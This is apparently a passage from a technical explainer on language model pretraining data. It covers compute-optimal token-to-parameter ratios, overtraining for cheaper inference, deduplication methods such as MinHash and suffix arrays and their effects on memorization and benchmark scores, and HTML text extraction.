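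| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Actual split | Split at 20:1 | Predicted loss, actual | Predicted loss, 20:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 175B on 0.30T | 51B on 1.0T | 2.009 | 1.992 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 405B on 15.6T | 560B on 11T | 1.893 | 1.892 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 8B on 15T | 77B on 1.5T | 2.022 | 1.968 |

With the same compute, OpenAI could have trained a model less than a third the size of GPT-3 on more than three times as many tokens. The predicted improvement in loss, 0.017, is more significant than it looks because most of the loss is the constant E, which no amount of training removes. By the same formula, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60 percent of the training compute. It would also have needed less than a third as much compute for each token it processed for users.

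### How Meta chose 405 billion parameters

For Llama 3, Meta estimated the best number of training tokens from its own experiments instead of relying on DeepMind's constants. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how the team repeated the method of fixed compute budgets on its own data, with models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters and budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. For each budget, the team found the number of tokens that gave the lowest loss, then fitted a power law relating that number to compute. The exponent was 0.53, so the best number of tokens per parameter rises slowly with compute.

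For a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times the largest one tested, the law gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. An extrapolation this long is very sensitive to the exponent. The coefficient (0.29) and exponent (0.53) printed in the report give only about 10.5 trillion tokens, and getting 16.55 trillion would require an exponent of 0.538.

An error of that size would have raised the model's loss only slightly, because the curves of loss against model size become flatter around their minimum as compute increases. Meta's team noticed this and settled on 405 billion parameters. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts a difference in loss of less than 0.001 between Meta's choice and a model with 560 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens. Because loss changes so little near the optimum, the token-to-parameter ratios of successful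 models are weak evidence of where the optimum lies.

The 52-fold rise in tokens from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 is the product of three factors. Applying the 20:1 rule at GPT-3's compute multiplies its tokens by 3.4. Raising compute 121-fold at the same ratio multiplies them by √121, or 11. Meta's higher ratio of 39 tokens per parameter multiplies them by another 1.4. More compute was therefore the largest factor, but it raised token counts this much only because developers had adopted the corrected law. If tokens had grown from GPT-3's level with the 2020 exponent of 0.27, Llama 3.1 would have been trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

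### Training small models past the optimum

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20:1 ratio is optimal only for minimizing loss with a fixed training budget. A developer must also pay for inference, the computation a model performs when people use it. Inference takes about 2N FLOP per token because it uses only the forward pass.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the two costs together:

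total compute = 6N × training tokens + 2N × inference tokens

"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" holds the model's loss fixed and finds the parameter count that minimizes the total compute for training and inference. A smaller model needs more training to reach the same loss, but processing each token afterward takes less compute. In one example, a developer plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data instead reduces total compute by 17 percent. For a 30-billion-parameter model expected to process 10 trillion tokens, switching to 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the training data reduces total compute by 28 percent.

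The savings in money can be larger than the savings in compute. Chips often run at 40 to 60 percent of their capacity in training, but this can fall to about 1 percent when a model generates text, because it produces one token at a time. A developer who trains a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and uses it for 2 trillion tokens wastes only 1.3 percent of the compute but pays 36 percent more than for the cheapest model of equal quality.

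These percentages are illustrative, since Sardana and colleagues used DeepMind's original constants. The calculation also assumes that a developer can forecast demand before training. The main argument doesn't depend on the constants or an exact forecast, because a smaller model that can reach the required loss always becomes cheaper with enough use.

Llama 3 8B is an extreme example, with about 1,900 training tokens per parameter. A 20:1 ratio would have required only 160 billion tokens, so nearly all of its 15 trillion were overtraining. Meta used more compute to train this small model than DeepMind had used for Chinchilla. According to the refitted formula, a 33-billion-parameter model trained on 660 billion tokens would have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute. But it would need about 50 billion more FLOP for each token of use. After about 12 trillion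 tokens of use, the compute saved by running the 8-billion-parameter model would equal the extra compute used to train it. That would take more than three years at 10 billion tokens a day, though the financial break-even point would come sooner because text generation is inefficient. Meta also released the parameters publicly, so much of the saving goes to other people who run the model.

A formula fitted to ordinary training runs probably overestimates the benefit of overtraining. Sardana and colleagues tested this by training 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, using between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling throughout that range, but the formula overestimated the gains at higher ratios when it was fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter. They tested ratios above 1,000 only on the smallest model, so Llama 3 8B was trained at a higher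 ratio than any they tested on models near its size.

Scaling-law fits are generally less reliable when the training runs cover few tokens-per-parameter ratios. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted scaling laws to runs that all had the same ratio and tested them at other ratios. On average, the Chinchilla formula explained 78 percent of the variation in loss, and the 2020 formula explained 50 percent. A developer who plans to overtrain a model therefore needs to include overtrained test runs in the fit.

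### Why the ratio is unclear for mixture-of-experts models

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 670 training tokens per active parameter, which suggests heavy overtraining. Its training compute of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have been enough to train a conventional model with about 280 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. That model would need almost six times as much compute per token at inference, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro activates only 49 billion parameters for each token. The economic argument for a model that costs less to run therefore applies here too.

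But DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on only 21 tokens per total parameter. The Chinchilla formula uses a single parameter count, N, to determine both how much a model can learn, through A/N^α, and how much compute each token takes, through 6ND. This suits a conventional model, but in a mixture-of-experts model, compute depends on the active parameters, while the capacity to learn depends on the inactive ones as well. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro learned only as well as a conventional model with 49 billion parameters, it would be greatly overtrained. If it learned as well as one with 1.6 trillion, it would be close to Chinchilla's ratio. It presumably falls somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from either ratio.

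Chinchilla's experiments can't settle this because they used only conventional models. Hoffmann and colleagues mention an earlier study by Clark and colleagues, in which adding experts to mixture-of-experts models helped less as the models grew. But that study trained all its models on the same number of tokens, so it may have underestimated the benefit of adding experts.

Mixture-of-experts designs can also raise token counts without any decision to overtrain. When a developer reduces the active parameters and keeps compute constant, the number of tokens must rise by the same factor. This is probably part of why some later models were trained on more tokens than Llama 3.1 with much less compute. The savings at inference are smaller than the active parameter count suggests, however, because the hardware still has to hold all the parameters in memory.

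### Whether better data changes the optimal ratio

According to Besiroglu and colleagues, a 2024 DeepSeek study by Bi and colleagues found that tokens and parameters should grow roughly in proportion, but that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality data.

The formula shows why this could happen. If better text lowered B by 10 percent and left the other constants alone, the optimal ratio at a given compute budget would fall by about a quarter, from 20 tokens per parameter to 15. The developer would then train a larger model on fewer tokens. But filtering could easily change the other constants as well, so the formula alone isn't enough to predict the size or even the direction of the effect.

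Other results show little effect of data quality, at least on how the ratio changes with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their fixed-budget experiments on C4, a cleaned web corpus, and on computer code, and again found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally. Porian and colleagues got best ratios of 14 to 16 on RefinedWeb and 11 to 22 on a collection of pages linked from Reddit. Meta's ratio of 41, on carefully filtered text, is higher than Chinchilla's, though Meta's tokenizer and model design also differed. There is too little evidence to adjust the ratio for data quality without running new experiments.

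Data quality probably affects a model's abilities much more than it affects the best split of compute between model size and training tokens. The refitted formula predicts a slightly higher loss for Llama 3 8B than for GPT-3, yet Llama 3 8B scored 69.4 percent on MMLU and GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent. The formula treats tokens from all corpora as equal and ignores improvements in model design. It also leaves out Meta's post-training, which the MMLU score reflects, so it can't show how much of the gap came from better text.

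Filtering for better text also leaves less of it. DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered corpus built from Common Crawl, has about 3.8 trillion tokens. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) points out that this is less than the roughly 20 trillion that the Chinchilla rule requires for a model with 1 trillion parameters. Overtraining such a model would take even more tokens.

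## How duplicate text is removed and what that achieves

Web crawls contain a lot of repeated text. Common Crawl downloads many pages repeatedly over the years, news sites republish the same agency stories, and online shops generate thousands of pages from one template. When the developers of Olmo 3 assembled web text from 104 crawls, exact copies made up two thirds of the 38.7 billion documents that passed their first filters.

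Deduplication removes repeated text from a corpus. It makes a model far less likely to reproduce its training text word for word, and it saves the compute otherwise spent on processing the same text many times. The gains seem to come mainly from removing copies of text that is repeated a very large number of times. Removing every duplicate of a page can make a corpus worse, because good pages often have more copies than bad ones.

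### Exact copies

The simplest method uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. Identical texts always get the same hash, and different texts almost never do. Developers compute a hash for every document, group the documents by hash and keep one from each group. They never have to compare two documents directly, so this works even for billions of documents.

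Some developers save memory with a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at zero. Each document's hashes determine a few positions in the row, and the software sets those bits to one. If all the bits for a new document are already one, the software treats it as a duplicate. A Bloom filter never misses an exact copy, but it sometimes drops a new document because earlier ones happened to set the same bits.

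Exact matching misses duplicates that differ by even one character. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found pages in C4 that advertised flights in the same words except for details such as the country, the months and the airports. RealNews, a collection of news articles from Common Crawl, had already been deduplicated by removing articles whose first 100 characters matched. Lee and colleagues still identified 13.6 percent of its training articles as near-duplicates, often the same story with slightly different formatting.

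### Near-duplicates

To find near-duplicates, developers need a measure of similarity. They usually cut each document into overlapping sequences of five words, or 5-grams. If A and B are the sets of 5-grams in two documents, the similarity *s* is the number of 5-grams that both documents contain, divided by the number that at least one of them contains:

s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Computing this for every pair would take far too long. Olmo 3's pool still had 12.8 billion documents after exact copies were removed, which makes about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs. MinHash, a method that Andrei Broder published in 1997, replaces each document with a short list of numbers called its signature. The software applies a hash function to every 5-gram in the document and keeps only the smallest result. It repeats this with many different hash functions, and the smallest results form the signature.

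For any one hash function, two documents have the same smallest value with probability *s*. The hash function in effect puts all the 5-grams of both documents in a random order, with each equally likely to come first. The smallest values match exactly when the 5-gram that comes first in this order appears in both documents. The probability of this is the number of shared 5-grams divided by the total, which is *s*.

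Locality-sensitive hashing then finds similar signatures without comparing them all. The software splits each signature into *b* bands of *r* values and counts two documents as a match if all *r* values agree in at least one band. It finds these matches by grouping documents on each band, just as it would group exact copies. The probability of a match takes four steps to derive:

- All *r* values in a given band agree with probability s^r.
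- At least one value in that band differs with probability 1 − s^r.
- All *b* bands contain a difference with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
- At least one band agrees completely with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 14 bands of 8 values to build FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl releases. For two documents with a similarity of 0.75, s⁸ is 0.100, and (1 − 0.100)¹⁴ is about 0.23, so the probability of a match is 77 percent. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 values. The formula gives these probabilities for the two settings:

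| Similarity | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | almost 100% |

Both settings put the similarity threshold at about 0.75, but the larger one separates duplicates from other documents more sharply and requires 9,000 hash functions instead of 112. Penedo and colleagues accepted more mistakes near the threshold to save compute and storage. Lee and colleagues also checked each match, counting two documents as duplicates only if turning one into the other would take few edits relative to their length.

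The software then joins matches into clusters. If documents A and B both match C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. Penedo and colleagues kept a random document from each cluster, while Olmo 3's developers kept the one with the latest crawl date. Most of the clusters that Lee and colleagues found in C4 had only two documents, but the largest had 250,933.

Small, scattered changes lower the similarity disproportionately, because each changed word affects five 5-grams. Two 1,000-word pages that differ in every twentieth word share 95 percent of their words, but their similarity is only about 0.6. With 14 bands of 8, the software would find this pair about one time in five. MinHash can therefore miss pages made from a template with many blanks.

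*LSHBloom* (2024), which proposes a memory-saving version of MinHash, compares several deduplication methods on test collections with varying shares of duplicates. It reports that the MinHash methods were among the most precise, meaning that few of the documents they flagged were not duplicates. The paragraph-level method from the open corpus Dolma found fewer than 40 percent of the duplicates. DCLM's method found most of them but also flagged many documents that weren't duplicates, especially when duplicates were rare.

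### Repeated passages and lines

MinHash compares whole documents, so it can miss a long passage that two otherwise different documents share. Suppose two websites publish the same 600-word article, each followed by 400 words of its own readers' comments. The similarity is about 600/1,400, or 0.43, and with 14 bands of 8 the chance of a match is under 2 percent.

Software can find such passages with a suffix array. It joins the corpus into one long sequence and lists every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. The string "ana" occurs twice in the word, and the two entries that begin with it, "ana" and "anana", are next to each other. Copies of a passage anywhere in a corpus likewise produce neighboring entries, so one scan of the list finds every repeated passage. When two documents shared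 a passage of at least 50 tokens, Lee and colleagues deleted it from one of them.

At 8 bytes per token, a suffix array for a trillion tokens would fill 8 terabytes of memory. Developers therefore usually divide a large corpus into shards and search each one separately, which leaves copies in different shards undetected. For Olmo 3, the developers used 57 shards and looked for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes. They kept at least one copy of each passage and removed 14 percent of the remaining text.

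Line-level removal takes less computation. The software hashes each line, counts how often each hash occurs and deletes lines whose count exceeds a limit. This works well for menus and cookie notices, which websites repeat exactly. It misses duplicates that differ by even one character unless the developers first standardize the text, for example by replacing all numbers with the same symbol.

### The three stages in Llama 3

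Meta combined these methods to build the training corpus for Llama 3, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes:

1. **Web addresses.** For each address in the whole dataset, Meta kept only the most recent version of the page. This requires no comparison of texts and removes most repeat visits by the crawler.
2. **Documents.** Meta ran MinHash across the whole dataset to remove near-duplicates at different addresses.
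3. **Lines.** Meta divided the documents into groups of 30 million and removed lines that appeared more than six times in a group.

For languages other than English, Meta applied the document and line stages within each language.

The limit for lines is strict, since six appearances in 30 million documents is one in every 5 million. A well-known quotation or a common line of code could easily exceed it. Meta's team inspected the deleted lines and found menus and cookie warnings, but also "frequent high-quality text". They kept the rule because their evaluations "showed strong improvements", though the report gives no figures for this step. The rule also leaves some repetition, because a line that appears five times in every group survives no matter how many groups there are.

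Line removal can't catch repetition inside a single line, such as a long error message that repeats itself. To catch this, Meta used a separate filter that measured how much of a line consisted of repeated word sequences.

### Memorization

Deduplication most clearly affects how much training text a model reproduces. Lee and colleagues trained three models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, for about two epochs. One was trained on C4 as published, another on C4 with near-duplicate documents removed, and the third on C4 with repeated passages removed. Each model then generated 100,000 texts of up to 512 tokens without a prompt. The researchers counted a token as memorized if it was part of a 50-token sequence that also appeared in the training data.

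| Training text | Memorized output after one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| C4 as published | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Removing near-duplicates from C4 took out only 3 percent of the documents but reduced memorized output tenfold after one epoch and sixfold after two. Most of what the model copied evidently came from a small part of the dataset. One 61-word passage about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times.

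Prompts can draw out much more memorized text. When the researchers gave the model trained on the original C4 the first 32 tokens of a duplicated training document, it continued with nearly the original text over 40 percent of the time. The models trained on deduplicated text did this less often, but they still copied more from documents that had been duplicated in C4 than from unique ones. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports a further test of the same three models, which confirmed that deduplication reduces memorization. The results also suggested that some memorization remains because no method fast enough for a large corpus finds every copy.

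These figures don't measure harm directly, because Lee and colleagues counted a stock phrase and a private phone number in the same way. Much of the memorized text they looked at was fairly innocuous, and some memorization is useful, for example when a model has to answer factual questions without looking anything up. Deduplication also doesn't protect private information, since it leaves one copy of a medical record in the corpus.

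### Training efficiency

Deduplicated text also takes less compute to train on, because each epoch is shorter. Lee and colleagues report that deduplication shrank their datasets by up to 19 percent, but that figure comes from RealNews. They trained their models on C4, which shrank by at most 7 percent, so their experiments support only the smaller saving.

The smaller datasets didn't make the models worse. Lee and colleagues measured perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) on Wikipedia text and a collection of news sentences. After deduplication, perplexity was about equal or lower, in some cases by 10 percent, which corresponds to a drop in loss of about 0.1. They trained each large model only once, but removing repeated passages lowered the large model's perplexity on Wikipedia text by almost 3 points, compared with a variation of about 1 point among their small models.

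Testing on an ordinary sample of the web can hide this benefit, because a model can lower its loss there partly by learning which texts the web repeats. When validation examples had near-copies in C4's training set, the models trained on deduplicated text predicted them less well than the model trained on all the copies. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that small models trained on deduplicated C4 had a higher loss on validation text from regular C4, probably for the same reason.

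### Overlap between training and test text

Duplicates can also inflate a model's evaluation scores when they appear in both the training and evaluation data. Lee and colleagues found that 4.6 percent of the documents in C4's validation set and 14.4 percent of those in RealNews's were near-copies of training documents. In their own versions of the datasets, they removed this overlap by deleting the training copies and keeping those in the validation or test set.

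"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" also reports results for existing models. Transformer-XL, an earlier language model, had a perplexity of 21.8 on a full benchmark of news sentences, where lower is better. It scored 10.1 on sentences with near-copies in its training set and 23.6 on the rest, so the overlap improved its overall result by about 8 percent. Some of the difference may arise because frequently copied text is easier to predict anyway.

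Deduplicating a corpus doesn't remove benchmark questions from it, because a question that appears only once has no duplicate. Developers need a separate step to compare the corpus with the benchmarks. For GPT-3, OpenAI tried to remove training documents that shared a sequence of 13 words with a test example. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study that found up to 14.4 percent of a benchmark's test examples in C4, word for word apart from capitalization and punctuation. Such matching won't find paraphrases or translations.

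Outsiders usually can't check whether a developer has done this well. Islam and Zaman found that even open-weight developers document too little about it. When a model trained on a larger corpus scores higher on a benchmark, part of the improvement could come from additional test questions in that corpus.

### The cost of heavily repeated text

*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) found that repeated text can do much more harm than wasting the compute spent on it. The Anthropic team trained models of various sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, 90 percent of these tokens were unique, and the other 10 percent came from repeating a small subset.

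A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 100 million tokens, or 0.1 percent of the total, were repeated 100 times and so made up a tenth of its training data. It then performed like a model with 400 million parameters according to the paper's abstract, or close to one with 340 million according to its results section. Leaving out that tenth would have done much less harm. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, training this model on 90 billion tokens instead of 100 billion raises the loss by about 0.008, while halving its parameters raises it by about 0.105.

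The harm depended on how often the text was repeated. Repeating a larger subset a few times did little damage, and so did repeating a tiny subset thousands of times. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a model can't memorize a large subset it sees only a few times, while memorizing a tiny one takes up little of its capacity. They suggest that between these extremes, the model can memorize the subset but has to use much of its capacity to do so.

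Their rough numbers show why training would favor this. Loss is about 2.0 for an 800-million-parameter model, about 2.2 for a model half that size, and 0 on perfectly memorized text. If the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth of its training data and predicts everything else only as well as the smaller model, its average loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98. This is slightly below 2.0, so training can lower the average loss while making the model worse on new text.

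Repeated data did the most harm to the models' ability to copy text within a passage. When 3 percent of the training data was repeated at the worst rate, the models' loss on ordinary text matched that of models up to 15 percent smaller. But on a test that repeated one paragraph 11 times, they did only as well as models with a third of the parameters. Models use the same kind of skill to pick up a name or a format from a prompt.

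These numbers are hard to apply to real corpora, where some texts have two copies and others have thousands. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated their results to models with hundreds of billions of parameters and predicted significant damage from repeating data only twice, but they assumed 100 billion training tokens and expected less damage from longer training. The experiments show that moderately large clusters of duplicates can harm a model, but they don't show that every duplicate does.

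### How much text deduplication removes

The share of text that deduplication removes varies enormously:

| Corpus | What the developers removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | near-duplicate documents | 3% of documents |
| FineWeb, each crawl separately | near-duplicate documents | 44% of tokens |
| SlimPajama | near-duplicate and short documents | 48% of tokens |
| Olmo 3's web text | exact copies, near-duplicates and repeated passages | 75% of documents |
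| FineWeb, all crawls together | near-duplicate documents | 89% of tokens |

SlimPajama is a 2023 corpus that the chip company Cerebras made by cutting RedPajama, an existing open corpus, from 1.21 trillion tokens to 627 billion. Much of the reduction came from MinHash deduplication, but Penedo and colleagues note that Cerebras also dropped short documents.

How much text deduplication removes depends mostly on how many crawls a corpus combines and how much repeated text its creators had already removed. C4 comes from a single crawl, and its creators had deleted repeated text before Lee and colleagues examined it. Olmo 3 and FineWeb each draw on about 100 crawls, and many pages appear in several of them.

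A web corpus can still contain many duplicates after deduplication, so its token count can greatly overstate how much different text it contains. *DataComp-LM* reports that running MinHash across all of DCLM-Baseline would remove 85 percent of its 3.2 billion documents, even though its developers had already deduplicated each of its 100 shards separately. If the removed documents are of average length, about 0.6 trillion of the corpus's 3.8 trillion tokens would remain.

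### Why FineWeb kept copies from different crawls

Penedo and colleagues expected more deduplication to produce a better corpus. They began with 36 trillion tokens that had passed basic filters and ran MinHash across all 96 crawls, from newest to oldest, which left 4 trillion. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion of the remaining tokens. It scored only slightly better than a model trained on text without deduplication, and far below one trained on RefinedWeb.

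To find out why, they examined a crawl from 2013. Deduplication had removed about 460 billion of its tokens because the same pages appeared elsewhere, leaving 31 billion. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, which reduced it to 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on this text and another on the 31 billion tokens that had been kept. The model trained on the removed text did better. When they read samples, they found more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text in the part that deduplication had kept.

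Suppose, for example, that nine tenths of every crawl consists of good pages that stay online unchanged, and one tenth is junk that is different each time. Deduplicating ten crawls together leaves one copy of the good pages but all ten batches of junk, so the share of junk rises from 10 percent to 53 percent. In the real data, the effect was strongest in the oldest crawls, which lost up to 90 percent of their text because almost every lasting page also appeared in a newer crawl.

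Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each crawl separately. This left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on 350 billion of them performed as well as one trained on RefinedWeb. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of duplicate documents, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 (the number of crawls) can hurt performance.

Deduplicating a corpus in separate parts removes most copies from large clusters of duplicates but few from small ones. If developers divide a corpus into 100 random shards and keep one copy in each, a document with 10,000 copies is reduced to 100. A document with five copies keeps 4.9 of them on average, because two copies rarely end up in the same shard. FineWeb's crawls aren't random shards, but deduplicating each one separately has a similar effect. This pattern also fits the results of DCLM-Baseline,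 in which models were strong despite the many duplicates left in their training data. *DataComp-LM* gives two possible explanations: only large numbers of duplicates may do harm, or thorough deduplication may remove many good documents.

The FineWeb team also tried lighter ways of deduplicating across crawls, starting from the 20 trillion tokens. Keeping one document per web address removed 71.5 percent of the tokens, and keeping one copy of each line removed 77.8 percent. Both methods gave worse results than leaving the corpus unchanged, as did two other line-based methods.

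This seems to conflict with Meta's practice of deduplicating web addresses and documents across its whole dataset. Meta also used quality classifiers, which may have removed much of the junk that global deduplication leaves behind. The length of training differs too. FineWeb's 20 trillion tokens contain about five copies of a page on average, judging by the 4 trillion that survived deduplication across crawls. In a training run on 350 billion of those tokens, such a page would appear 0.09 times on average, so two copies would rarely appear, whereas in a run on 15 trillion it would appear almost four times. Penedo and colleagues point out this difficulty and illustrate it with a simulation.

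Their experiment is therefore good evidence that global deduplication can worsen the mix of pages, but much weaker evidence of how much repeated text harms a training run the size of Llama 3's.

### Duplicate counts as a sign of quality

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, separated these two effects. They drew 138 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline in several ways and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on each sample:

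| How they drew the sample | Average over 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Kept or dropped each group of duplicates as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Removed all duplicates, then sampled at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sampled documents at random | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Took one copy of each document with at least seven duplicates | 45.8 | 40.0 |

Keeping whole groups of duplicates preserved the repetition of the full corpus, which clearly did harm. This approach gave by far the worst results, with an MMLU score no better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

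But removing all duplicates before sampling was worse than sampling at random. Both samples contained few repeats because they took less than 4 percent of the corpus, so they differed mainly in which documents they included. With random sampling, a document with seven copies had about a 23 percent chance of appearing at least once, compared with less than 4 percent for a unique document. Deduplication removed this advantage and the score fell, apparently because documents with many copies were better on average.

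The last row supports this. Limiting the sample to documents with at least seven duplicates excluded over 96 percent of the documents, yet the model did about as well as with random sampling. The best result, an average of 46.1 and an MMLU score of 46.0, came from combining the duplicate count with a classifier's quality score and taking one copy of each top document.

The relationship may not hold for unfiltered text, because DCLM-Baseline had already passed strict quality filters, which would have removed much of the spam. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a 41-billion-token collection of European Portuguese pages, keeps one document per cluster and recommends repeating it more often if the cluster was large. It limits the weight of very large clusters, however, because they usually consist of spam or boilerplate.

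*FineWeb2* (2025), which covers many languages, ran its quality filters on duplicate clusters of each size and gave more weight to the sizes from which the filters removed the smallest share. It used the filters to set the weights because weights chosen by hand for one corpus don't transfer well to another, since smaller corpora have smaller clusters. It reports a strong improvement from repeating documents this way.

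The developers of Olmo 3 also treat a high duplicate count as a weak sign of quality, but they don't use it. They first removed as many duplicates as they could:

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Before deduplication | 38.7 billion |
| Exact copies removed | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicates removed | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages removed | 9.7 billion |

The developers then scored the documents with a quality classifier, repeated the best ones up to seven times, and dropped the worst. Their final mix contains 4.5 trillion tokens of web text from 3.15 billion different documents. This approach discards the information in the duplicate counts, but it lets the developers decide which documents to repeat, instead of leaving that to how often a page was crawled and copied.

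### Removing repeated passages from a deduplicated corpus

Even after document-level deduplication, much of a corpus consists of repeated lines. In August 2026, a Tencent team measured this in a web corpus already deduplicated with MinHash. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that lines occurring only once made up 54 percent of the text, while lines occurring more than 20 times made up 11 percent. The most frequent lines were mainly menus, copyright notices and advertisements. Less frequent ones included ordinary paragraphs and quotations.

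The team therefore designed a rule that keeps more copies of short or rare passages. The software splits documents at line breaks and sentence ends and replaces numbers with a standard symbol. It then counts how often each piece occurs in the whole corpus. For a piece that occurs *C* times and is *L* characters long, the number of copies to keep is:

T = 1 + (C × 0.97^(C−1) − 1) × (1 − L/512), rounded up

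The software keeps one copy of any repeated piece of text that is 512 characters or longer. It keeps four copies of a 64-character piece that occurs five times, but only one copy if the piece occurs 300 times. To avoid leaving fragments, it deletes text only where at least 100 consecutive characters are due for removal.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on FineWeb-Edu, a part of FineWeb selected for educational content. Their version had 6.28 trillion tokens, almost five times the size that Penedo and colleagues reported, so it was probably a larger or less strictly filtered release. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion total parameters on 295 billion tokens from each version of the corpus:

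| Deduplication | Corpus size | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original corpus | 6.28T | 51.89 |
| Near-duplicate documents (MinHash) | 1.01T | 51.51 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each piece | 0.80T | 52.14 |
| MinHash, then suffix arrays | 0.94T | 52.79 |
| MinHash, then the new rule | 0.91T | 52.90 |
| New rule without MinHash | not reported | 52.92 |

MinHash removed 84 percent of the corpus and slightly lowered the average score, in line with FineWeb's results. All four versions with repeated passages removed did better than the original corpus. Keeping a single copy of each passage was worse than keeping several, which suggests that moderate repetition of short passages does no harm.

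The differences are small, though, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show how much the scores vary by chance. The new rule beat suffix arrays by only 0.1 points. More than half of the gap between MinHash alone and the best version came from one benchmark, GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math problems. Each model was also trained on less than 5 percent of the original corpus, so this comparison has the same weakness as FineWeb's.

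The team found a larger gain on 562 billion tokens of web pages that contain code. Removing repeated passages reduced this corpus by 11 percent and raised the average score over five benchmarks from 38.0 to 41.4, with improvements on all five. But the team compared the new rule only with no deduplication, so a simpler method might have done just as well.

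## How text is extracted from web pages and filtered by rules

Developers first extract the text of each crawled page from its HTML, the code that controls how a browser displays it. They then remove pages and lines that look like junk, using rules with fixed thresholds such as a minimum length. Better extraction keeps more text and seems to improve its quality slightly. Simple rules usually improve a corpus too, but they discard most of a raw crawl. A careless rule can also remove good text, and can remove far more from some groups of writers than from others.

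### Getting text out of HTML

A typical web page surrounds its main text with boilerplate, such as menus, advertisements, footers and cookie notices. A program called a parser reads the HTML and tries to keep only the main text. Common Crawl also offers ready-made plain text, which C4 uses, but it includes many menus and advertisements. The Gopher, RefinedWeb, DCLM and Llama 3 teams started from the HTML instead.

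Trafilatura, the parser behind RefinedWeb and FineWeb, selects text by a page's structure and how densely each part is filled with text. Resiliparse, which DCLM's developers used, is faster and less selective. *FLUX* (2026), a preprint from the company BluBridge, compares the two on 10,000 Common Crawl files. Resiliparse extracted 54.6 billion tokens of English in 6.6 hours, while Trafilatura extracted 35.5 billion in 47 hours. But small models trained on Trafilatura's text averaged 43.3 percent on nine benchmarks, compared with 40.9 percent for those trained on Resiliparse's.

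Both parsers often damage code, formulas and tables. *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a parser built around a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The parser splits each page into blocks, and the model labels each block "main" or "other". The model can't invent text, because it only chooses which blocks to keep. Running it on all 300 billion pages of Common Crawl would take too much computation, so the parser groups pages that share a template, runs the model on one page per group and turns its labels into rules for the rest. This way, the model processes only 0.4 percent of the pages.

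The team tested the parsers on pages where human annotators had marked the main content. A score of 1 means a perfect match:

| Content | Trafilatura | Resiliparse | Model-based parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| All main text | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Code blocks | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| Formulas | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Tables | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.74 |

The team created this benchmark itself. On a collection of older benchmarks from other researchers, which compare only plain text, the new parser scored 0.80 and Trafilatura 0.78. Most of the new parser's advantage is probably on technical pages.

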